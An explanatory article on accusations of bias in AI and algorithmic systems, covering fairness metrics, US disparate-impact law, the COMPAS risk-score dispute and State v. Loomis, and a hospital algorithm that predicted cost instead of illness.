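# Accusations of bias in AI systems and how bias is weighed against other ethical concerns

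## What it means to accuse an AI system of bias

Bias in an AI system, also called algorithmic bias, means that the system systematically treats, serves or portrays groups of people differently in ways critics consider unfair. People have accused AI systems of bias when banks use them to judge loan applications, employers to screen job applicants, police to match faces, and hospitals to identify patients who need extra care. They have also accused chatbots, which answer the public's questions using language models (AI systems that learn from text to produce text).

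The argument over what counts as bias began before the AI systems now accused of it were built. In the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers proposed several mathematical definitions of a fair test, some of them competing. The debate had largely died out by the end of the 1970s. It revived after ProPublica journalists reported in 2016 that a risk score used in American courts was biased against Black defendants.

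### Five accusations under one word

The word covers at least five accusations, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

An accusation of bias may mean that a system makes more errors about one group than about others. For example, a bank's fraud filter might block recent immigrants' honest card payments twice as often as other customers'. To prove the accusation, an accuser has to know which payments were honest. The bank often finds this out, but outsiders seldom do.

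A system may select one group less often than another. For example, a letting agency's software might approve 60% of applicants from one ethnic group and 40% from another. Approval counts are enough to show this difference, but they cannot show whether the software was wrong about any applicant, because they don't record who would have paid the rent.

A system may treat identical cases differently, as when an insurer's website quotes Ms Jones a higher price than Mr Jones for the same car, address and driving record.

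A system may stereotype a group or leave it out, as when an image search for "CEO" returns almost only men. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) call this "representational harm", a term from Solon Barocas and colleagues, and distinguish it from allocative harm, in which a group loses an opportunity or a resource. It is hard to say what the right portrayal would be. Women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so results with one woman in twenty would have been accurate, but many people would still have objected. Suresh and Guttag think that no data can settle the question and that the people affected should have a say.

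Lastly, a system may favour one political side. For example, a chatbot might write a rude limerick about one party's leader but decline to write one about the leader of a rival party. Anyone who calls this bias needs some idea of where the political middle lies, and people with different politics disagree about that.

### Measuring errors and selection

Unequal errors and unequal selection are matters of arithmetic. Suppose a city's software flags benefit claimants for a fraud check. It scores 100 people, 50 from group A and 50 from group B, and investigators later establish who committed fraud. (The numbers are invented.)

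| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, fraud | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| Flagged, no fraud | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Not flagged, fraud | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Not flagged, no fraud | 20 | 36 | 56 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Most of the common measures are fractions of these cells, and they differ mainly in what goes underneath the line.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
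| Base rate | share of the group that has the outcome | 20/50 = 40% | 10/50 = 20% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Flag rate | share of the group that the system flags | 25/50 = 50% | 10/50 = 20% | 35/100 = 35% |
| False positive rate | of those without the outcome, the share flagged | 10/30 = 33% | 4/40 = 10% | 14/70 = 20% |
| False negative rate | of those with the outcome, the share missed | 5/20 = 25% | 4/10 = 40% | 9/30 = 30% |
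| Positive predictive value | of those flagged, the share with the outcome | 15/25 = 60% | 6/10 = 60% | 21/35 = 60% |

People can easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are mistaken. The software's false positive rate is 20%, meaning it flags 20% of honest claimants, but 40% of the people it flags are honest.

Three further terms describe comparisons between groups. Demographic parity means that the system flags or selects every group at the same rate. The software fails this test because it flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Equalized odds means that the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same in every group. The software fails this test too, since an honest person in group A is more than three times as likely to be flagged as an honest person in group B. It does satisfy predictive parity, which means that flags are equally reliable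 in every group, because 60% of flags are correct in both. The city can therefore truthfully say that its flags are equally reliable for everyone, even though group A is also right that its honest members bear more of the mistakes. When base rates differ, an imperfect system cannot in general equalize all of these measures at once.

Calibration means that a given score carries the same chance of the outcome in every group. The table allows only a rough check because it records whether people were flagged, not their underlying scores. If we treat "flagged" and "not flagged" as two scores, calibration holds for flagged people, 60% of whom are fraudsters in each group. It fails for unflagged people, since 5 of 25 (20%) are fraudsters in group A, compared with 4 of 40 (10%) in group B.

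People disagree about which measure should count as fairness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and made two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy parity by choosing qualified borrowers in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages matched. This can happen without ill will when the lender has little data on the second group. Second, parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. In the example, software that never erred would flag 40% of group A and 20% of group B, which violates parity but satisfies equalized odds. The paper also proposed a weaker standard, equal opportunity, for cases where the outcome is good, such as repaying a loan. It requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan in every group, but sets no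 requirement for those who would default.

A defender of parity can reply that both objections assume the recorded outcome is accurate. If investigators had looked harder at group A for years, its recorded fraud would be too high, and the "perfect" predictor would reproduce their habits. Hardt and colleagues concede something close to this. They prove that a test using only group, prediction and outcome cannot distinguish certain situations that people would judge quite differently, so one also has to know how the data were produced.

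### Where bias enters

Suresh and Guttag describe two imagined engineers. One builds a smile detector, notices that it misses women's smiles more often than men's, and shrinks the gap by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague tries the same fix on a hiring model that rates women as less suitable, but it doesn't work. The smile detector had too few examples of women, whereas the hiring model had learned from human assessors' ratings, and more ratings of the same kind only reinforced what it had already learned.

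Unrepresentative data is the best-known source of bias. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images used to train many vision systems, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Systems trained on it were worse at recognizing a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America and Western Europe. Test data can be unrepresentative too. In two common collections for testing face analysis, dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images, so a product could perform badly on them with very little effect on its overall score.

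Past decisions cause harm when developers treat them as the correct answers for a program to reproduce. From 1982 to 1986, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that followed the pattern of the school's earlier admissions. By one count, the program turned away as many as 60 women and ethnic minority applicants a year.

A proxy is a measurable thing that stands in for another, as a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. Deleting the "race" column from a dataset achieves little because enough of the other columns together will usually act as a proxy for race. In medicine, deleting it can even do harm. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure doctors use to diagnose diabetes, appear to vary by ethnicity and sex in complicated ways, so a single model that ignores these groups may suit none of them.

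Developers also have to choose what to predict, and the data often doesn't include what they care about. A college wants students who will succeed but predicts their grades instead, and a police force wants to predict crime but has records of arrests. These substitutes cause bias when they are wrong by different amounts for different groups, and more data won't correct that as it would random error. For example, supervisors who watch one group of factory workers more closely will find more mistakes in that group, and may treat this as a reason to watch it even more closely.

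Somebody has to set the threshold, the score above which the system flags, matches or rejects a person. Raising it produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. Engineering can't settle where to set it, because police may want to miss as few dangerous people as possible, while residents of the neighbourhoods they patrol may want as few innocent people stopped as possible.

How staff use the output matters as much. Courts have used scores that predict future crime to help decide the length of sentences, though the developers designed the scores to answer a different question. *ECHO* (2025) describes a common drift in which staff rely too much on a tool meant to assist them, and it ends up making decisions alone. Secrecy makes all these faults harder to find. US enforcement agencies said in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition,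 Consumer Protection* (2024) that the workings of many systems are unclear to most people and sometimes to the developer.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice burdens one protected group more than others and need does not justify it, even if no one intended to discriminate. *Select Issues* (2023), guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, applied disparate impact to hiring software in three steps. The first is whether the tool screens out one group disproportionately. If it does, the second is whether the employer can show that the tool is job-related and a business necessity.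 If the employer can, the third is whether another tool would work about as well and exclude fewer people from that group. An employer that buys the software from a vendor can still be liable.

For the first step, the EEOC has long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, that counts as evidence of adverse impact. In the EEOC's example, 80 White and 40 Black applicants take a personality test scored by an algorithm, and 48 White and 12 Black applicants pass. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio is 50%, well below the 80% threshold. At least 20 of the Black applicants would have had to pass to meet it.

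The rule alone proves little. Under the guidelines that contain it (EEOC, 2024 edition), a smaller gap may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. If three of five men and two of five women pass, the ratio is 67%, but the whole difference is one person. The rule's official standing is also in doubt because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, has called the EEOC's reading of disparate impact unconstitutional, though the statute itself still allows disparate-impact claims.

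The doctrines of disparate treatment and disparate impact can conflict. Hardt and colleagues achieve equalized odds by giving each group its own threshold. An employer who set a lower pass mark for one race would be treating applicants differently because of race, so correcting disparate impact this way may itself be disparate treatment.

### The correspondence audit

Researchers use correspondence audits to test for different treatment of identical cases. They submit applications that differ only in a cue to the applicant's identity, usually the name, and compare the replies. With human employers, they generally write two similar résumés, because identical ones would arouse suspicion, and assign the names at random. With software, they can submit the same résumé under hundreds of names and repeat each submission in case the answer varies.

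Suppose a researcher sends out 500 pairs of job applications, with one in each pair under a typically White name and the other under a typically Black name. Both applications get an interview in 60 pairs, and neither does in 385. Only the application with the White name gets one in 40 pairs, and only the one with the Black name in 15. The interview rates are therefore 20% for White names and 15% for Black names, but the evidence that names matter comes from the 55 pairs where the replies differ. If names made no difference, those pairs would split about evenly, and 40 or more would favor the White name by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

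This kind of audit is an experiment in which the two copies of a résumé differ only in the name, so only the name can explain a difference in the results. That difference may not reflect race alone, because employers may also infer class or age from a name. An audit also can't detect most disparate impact. If a tool marks down gaps in employment, which women have more often than men, both copies lose the same points and the audit doesn't reveal the effect.

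### What reducing bias may cost

Mitigation is any step meant to reduce bias, whether it changes the data, the training, the threshold, the prompt or the way people use the output. It may conflict with six other goals.

Accuracy is the goal researchers discuss most. If the city in the example wanted parity at group B's rate of 20%, it would have to drop 15 of its 25 flags in group A. With only the flags to go on, it would have to choose at random, on average sparing 6 honest people and letting 9 more fraudsters through. Safety can suffer in a similar way when police require a closer match before acting on a face search and lose leads as a result. Privacy is a concern because comparing groups requires recording who belongs to which. The EEOC's guidelines require employers to keep such records by race and sex and to guard against their misuse. Free expression is at stake when a company or government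 decides what a chatbot may say or an image generator may draw. Cost is another concern, since one annual federal report on the race and sex of employees takes American employers an estimated 5.2 million hours and $273 million a year, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The last goal is attention to other harms, including catastrophic ones, since legislators and researchers have limited time.

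Mitigating bias does not always require a tradeoff. The extra pictures that repaired the smile detector did not make it work less well for men. The EEOC pointed out that developing an algorithm often yields several versions that work about equally well, so an employer can choose the least discriminatory one with little or no loss in performance. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) cites research in which accuracy and fairness rose together once developers collected more data or corrected for bias in their existing data. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), a standard technique for adding variety to training data, not designed to address bias, improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets. Methods that directly penalized gaps between groups did well on fairness measures but showed pronounced trade-offs.

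*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reports contrary evidence from tabular data (rows and columns of facts about people), the kind that lenders and benefit offices hold. It tested eight mitigation methods and found that gains for one group came with losses for another. A plausible explanation is that more or better data lets a system learn something new, whereas many of the other methods only move its errors from one group to another. Either way, companies or agencies that claim a trade-off and critics who deny one should both provide some evidence from the system in question.

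## A criminal risk score that was fair by one measure and unfair by another

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is the risk score that ProPublica called biased in 2016. Northpointe, now called Equivant, sold it to courts and corrections departments as a way to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. COMPAS rates each person from 1 to 10 using criminal records and a questionnaire, and it does not use race as an input. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In Broward County, Florida, judges used the scores to help decide whom to release before trial.

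### The figures on each side

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters tested the score. They obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the county sheriff, kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial, and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted someone as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, and they treated any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. They then compared the results for Black and white defendants.

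| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation on error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score. The choice of cutoff doesn't explain the gap. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above as flags, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a ratio of about three to one.

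Northpointe replied that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everybody, and that COMPAS met this test. The last row of the table supports the company. A medium or high score was right 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% of the time for white ones, so if anything it slightly understated Black defendants' risk of being arrested again. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in individual scores. Among defendants with a score of 7, 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants reoffended.

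According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's dataset contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity ProPublica reported remains.

### Why both findings were true

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that simple arithmetic connects the two sides' figures. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who reoffend is pN, and the score flags all of them except the share it misses, which makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, then for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. The false positive rate,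 FPR, is that number divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. N cancels, leaving

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups have reoffending rates of 52% and 39%, close to Broward's, and that in both groups 60% of flags are right and the score misses 35% of reoffenders.

- Higher base rate: (0.52/0.48) × (0.40/0.60) × 0.65 = 0.47
- Lower base rate: (0.39/0.61) × (0.40/0.60) × 0.65 = 0.28

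The false positive rates are 47% and 28%, although the score is equally reliable and equally thorough in both groups. With 1,000 people in each group, the score wrongly flags about 225 of the 480 people in the first group who do not reoffend, and 169 of the 610 in the second. The first group's rate is higher because it has more flags in total, and therefore more wrong ones, but fewer people who do not reoffend.

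A county that wanted a false positive rate of 28% in both groups would have to give up either equally reliable flags or equal false negative rates. If it kept flags equally reliable, the score would have to miss about 62% of reoffenders in the first group instead of 35%. If it kept the false negative rates equal, flags would be right 72% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same flag differently depending on race. In Broward, the false negative rates were also unequal, which widened the gap in false positive rates.

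In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. Their three conditions were that the score is calibrated in each group, that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. No score can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

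A short calculation shows why. If a score is calibrated, then the scores in a group, read as probabilities, add up to the number of people who reoffend. Write x for the average score of those who reoffend and y for the average score of those who don't. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in two groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0. The score then predicts perfectly, giving every reoffender 100% and everyone else 0%. When the base rates are equal, the conflict disappears, since even a useless score that gives everyone the base rate meets all three conditions.

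Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. COMPAS met neither requirement. It was right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as people with no expertise in criminal justice, and the groups' base rates in Broward differed by 12 percentage points. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risk without software. Anyone who assesses risk in groups with different base rates has to choose which fairness measure to violate, as Amsterdam later did with its welfare fraud model.

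### Whether false positive rates ought to be equal

The mathematics does not determine which measure to give up. The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that the choice is easy because unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves.

Long imagines a teacher marking papers from two sections of a class. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, while in Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher uses the same rubric for both, and 80% of the Bs given in each section are correct, which leaves 2 wrong Bs in Section 1 and 4 in Section 2. If a B counts as a flag, the false positive rate is 2 in 20 (10%) in Section 1 and 4 in 10 (40%) in Section 2. A Section 2 student who wrongly gets a B can complain about the mistake, but Long thinks this student has no reason to wish to be in Section 1, where the teacher would have applied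 the same rubric. The argument is that if members of a group have no reason to prefer belonging to the other group, the gap in rates gives them no complaint of unfair treatment as a group.

In a second example, a county would use COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. To equalize false positive rates, it would have to set a higher threshold for Black applicants, so it would turn some of them away while paying white applicants at the same risk. Long concludes that fairness requires thresholds that reflect how much harm each kind of error does. If detention harms Black defendants more than white ones, that harm, rather than the base rate, may justify a higher threshold for them.

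This is persuasive about the classroom, where moving a student to another section leaves the paper unchanged. But a Black defendant's record might not have been the same if he had been white. If police stop Black people more often for the same conduct, he might have had fewer prior arrests and a lower score, which would give him a reason to prefer the other group. Long concedes much of this. He writes that recidivism is not the same as rearrest, and that if biased policing makes the two differ, COMPAS is miscalibrated for recidivism, which is what judges care about. He regards that as the real fault, and thinks equalizing false positive rates happens to lead to the right correction for the wrong reason.

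Suppose half the people in each of two groups commit a new crime, and police arrest 90% of the offenders in one group but 60% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 45% and 30%. A score calibrated to arrests will rate the first group as 50% riskier than the second, although the two are equally likely to reoffend. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) centre their case against COMPAS on this problem. They point out that no reliable data exists on who commits crimes, only data on who gets arrested. They also report that the COMPAS data contains racial bias and that common prediction models make it worse.

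The objection weakens ProPublica's figures as well as Northpointe's. Both sides counted arrests, so some of the white defendants labeled "false positives" may have reoffended without being arrested. Nobody can tell from the Broward records how much of the 12-point difference in base rates comes from policing.

Even with perfect records, calibration would not prove that a score is fair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. Among both Black and white defendants, 20% reoffend, and the official detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. He uses all the information he has to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores that information for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. Each score matches the average reoffending rate of the people who receive it, and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the only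 defendants detained are the Black defendants scored at 40%.

Differences in error rates can also lead to unequal punishment. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone flagged as high risk a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added a year, Broward's rates would add about two and a half months more, on average, to the sentences of Black defendants who did not reoffend than to those of white defendants who did not. Long could answer that courts should raise the threshold for everyone or end detention before trial, which he thinks is plausibly the fairest policy in most cases. Either change would reduce the burden, but any remaining flags would still affect the groups unequally.

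### Women's scores and State v. Loomis

By Northpointe's own standard, COMPAS was unfair to women in Broward. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who read the rating the same way for both sexes would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward did not use it. Specialists already knew of the problem. An earlier version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) noted that initial tests of COMPAS and a federal risk score had suggested bias by sex but not by race, meaning that the scores predicted differently for men and women.

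The obvious fix is for the score to take sex into account, but the defendant in the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) objected to that. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge cited the rating, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation. Loomis appealed, arguing that the score violated his right to due process because its workings were secret, it described groups rather than individuals, and it took sex into account.

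Loomis argued that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state maintained that it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. They could not resolve the disagreement because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret. The court did not need to decide who was right. It reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both, and that using sex to improve accuracy "serves the interests of institutions and defendants, rather than a discriminatory purpose." It added that Loomis had not shown that the judge actually relied on his sex.

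The reference to defendants' interests fits women better than it fits Loomis. If a score counts sex as a risk factor, a man gets a higher score than an otherwise identical woman, so greater accuracy would work against him. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the judgment left open whether counting sex in a risk score violates that constitutional guarantee. In 1976 the US Supreme Court relied on equal protection to strike down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, even though the state had statistics to support the distinction.

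Although Loomis lost, the Wisconsin Supreme Court restricted how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a COMPAS score must also warn that the formula is secret, that no one had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. A judge can easily comply with these rules formally while still being influenced by the score. The sentencing judge in Loomis's case said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the court accepted this.

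### What equal rates would cost in public safety

Corbett-Davies and colleagues tried to measure the tradeoff between fairness and preventing crime in Broward. They started with a rule that detains defendants whose chance of committing a violent crime exceeds a threshold. A county willing to detain five people to prevent one violent crime would set the threshold at 20%. The rule that best balances crimes prevented against people detained applies the same threshold to everybody. They proved that the best rule with equal detention rates across races, or with equal false positive rates, generally needs a different threshold for each race, so people at the same risk would go free or stay in jail depending on their race.

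They then estimated the effects with data on 3,377 Black and white defendants. They used their own, slightly more accurate model instead of COMPAS. Every version of the rule detained 30% of defendants. The table compares each constraint with the single threshold.

| Constraint | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
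| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" here means that the single threshold would have released the person. Under equal false positive rates, 14 of every 100 people in detention would be detained only because of the constraint, and an equal number of riskier people would go free. But the single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

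These estimates assume a fixed detention rate of 30% and, by design, exclude long-term effects. They also rely on arrest data, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai criticize. If that data exaggerates Black defendants' risk, a constraint that lowers their scores may make the predictions more accurate, and some of the apparent loss of safety is measurement error. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that fairness constraints on COMPAS do not reduce "the type of accuracy that matters." But they too lack a record of crimes that led to no arrest, so they can more easily cast doubt on the 7% and 9% estimates than show that the constraints cause no loss of safety.

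### How scores change judges' decisions

The estimates also assume that the rule makes the decision, but in practice a judge does. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of another score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in four Utah counties. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. Judges there make the first decision about bail from written files, without a hearing. The researchers gave them the PSA's scores and recommendation for only some defendants, chosen at random.

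Across 9,855 cases, judges released 23.6% of defendants without cash bail when they saw the PSA and 18.3% when they did not, a difference too large to put down to chance. Judges who saw the PSA still often overruled it, demanding cash bail although it recommended release in 46.1% of cases. The same mismatch occurred in 52.7% of the cases where judges did not see the PSA.

Other places saw smaller or shorter-lived effects. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) draws on an earlier PSA trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which assigned cases over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), giving judges the PSA in an earlier trial had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The same paper describes research on Virginia, where judges received risk scores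 when sentencing people for felonies. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The tool did not produce the public safety gains its designers expected.

Judges who decide without risk scores are not a neutral standard either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a 2018 comparison in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk, mostly of missing court, almost as often as defendants with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed more defendants at every level of risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest. A score could make such decisions more consistent if judges followed it.

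Imai and colleagues object to risk scores for a different reason, which would apply even to a score that was fair by every measure. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, but a judge also needs to know whether bail would change that. With or without bail, some defendants would commit no crime and others would commit one. Bail would prevent a third group from committing a crime and make a fourth group more likely to commit one. Two people with the same score can belong to different groups, so a judge can't tell from the score which group a defendant is in.

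## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

In Broward County, nobody could check the risk scores against the crimes people had committed, because the only records were of arrests. Hospitals, however, can compare a score with patients' diagnoses and test results. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) did this for a commercial algorithm that large American health systems used to choose patients for extra care.

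### How the score chose patients

The algorithm helped select patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programs are expensive, so health systems try to reserve them for the patients who need them most. Health systems and insurers apply similar tools to about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates.

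The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, which listed age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrollment, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

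The score predicted how much the patient's care would cost in the coming year. Cost was a reasonable proxy for need because sicker people generally cost more, insurers already had the figures, and one purpose of the program was to save money. The rest of the industry also predicted cost. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them on how well they did so.

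The score was close to calibrated as a prediction of cost, so the algorithm was fair by the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score, so the algorithm was not calibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score.

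The two findings are consistent because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that each condition leads to $2,000 of care for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will both cost $8,000. Even an algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will give them the same score, although the Black patient is sicker, so more accurate cost prediction can't fix this.

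Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including distrust of doctors, doctors' own biases, and barriers that come with poverty, such as inflexible jobs and difficulty getting transport or childcare. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, in which patients accepted more preventive care from Black doctors. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which may mean that they often got care late.

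### What happened when the target changed

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which correcting the bias raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers compared the White patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The procedure measures the size of the disparity, but a hospital could not use it to select patients because it relies on illness recorded after the scores came out.

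A more practical test was to train new models on the same kind of data, still without race, and change only what they learned to predict (the target). The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
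| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The model became worse at finding expensive patients but much better at finding sick ones, and it was about as good as before at finding those who would need emergency or hospital care. Even an insurer that cared only about money would have had a reason to stop predicting total cost, because care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the model trained on avoidable cost predicted those best. That model also selected a group with a larger share of Black patients than the model trained on total cost did.

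The hospital could correct its algorithm without disparate treatment, because it could keep a single threshold and continue to ignore race. Equalizing error rates in Broward would have required a different threshold for each race and, by one estimate, led to more violent crime. The hospital's correction worked because it had data that measured illness more directly than cost did.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers then worked with the company to make the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

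Doctors' judgment had corrected much less of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. If it had chosen the patients in each band of scores whom the researchers' model predicted to be sickest, 26.9% would have been Black.

The new target, a count of chronic conditions, may still understate need among people with poor access to care, because those who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. Separately, the program assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from its nurses and appointments.

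### Race in kidney and lung equations

The care-management score was biased even though it didn't use race. Doctors have also relied on equations that deliberately include race, and removing race from them has had more mixed effects.

A widely used 2009 equation estimated kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. If two patients of the same age and sex had the same creatinine level and an unadjusted estimate of 18, the Black patient's estimate would rise to 20.9. American transplant rules let patients start accumulating waiting time at 20 or below, so only the non-Black patient would qualify. In 2021 a task force of US kidney specialists recommended an equation without race. The change helps some Black patients reach the transplant list sooner, but a lower estimate can also lead a doctor to reduce or withhold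 drugs that the kidneys clear, including some for cancer and diabetes.

Lung tests involve a similar choice. A technician measures how much air a patient can blow out and compares it with the amount expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The 2012 equations of the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international group that sets these standards, also adjusted for race. They set lower expected values for Black patients, so a weak result could pass as normal. The group's newer equations apply the same standard regardless of race.

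In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the newer equations moved 621 Black patients (22.8%) to a more severe category and 7 to a less severe one. They moved 1,100 White patients (19.3%) to a less severe category and 10 to a more severe one. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found that Black patients at a safety-net hospital had fewer normal results after the change, while White and Hispanic patients had more.

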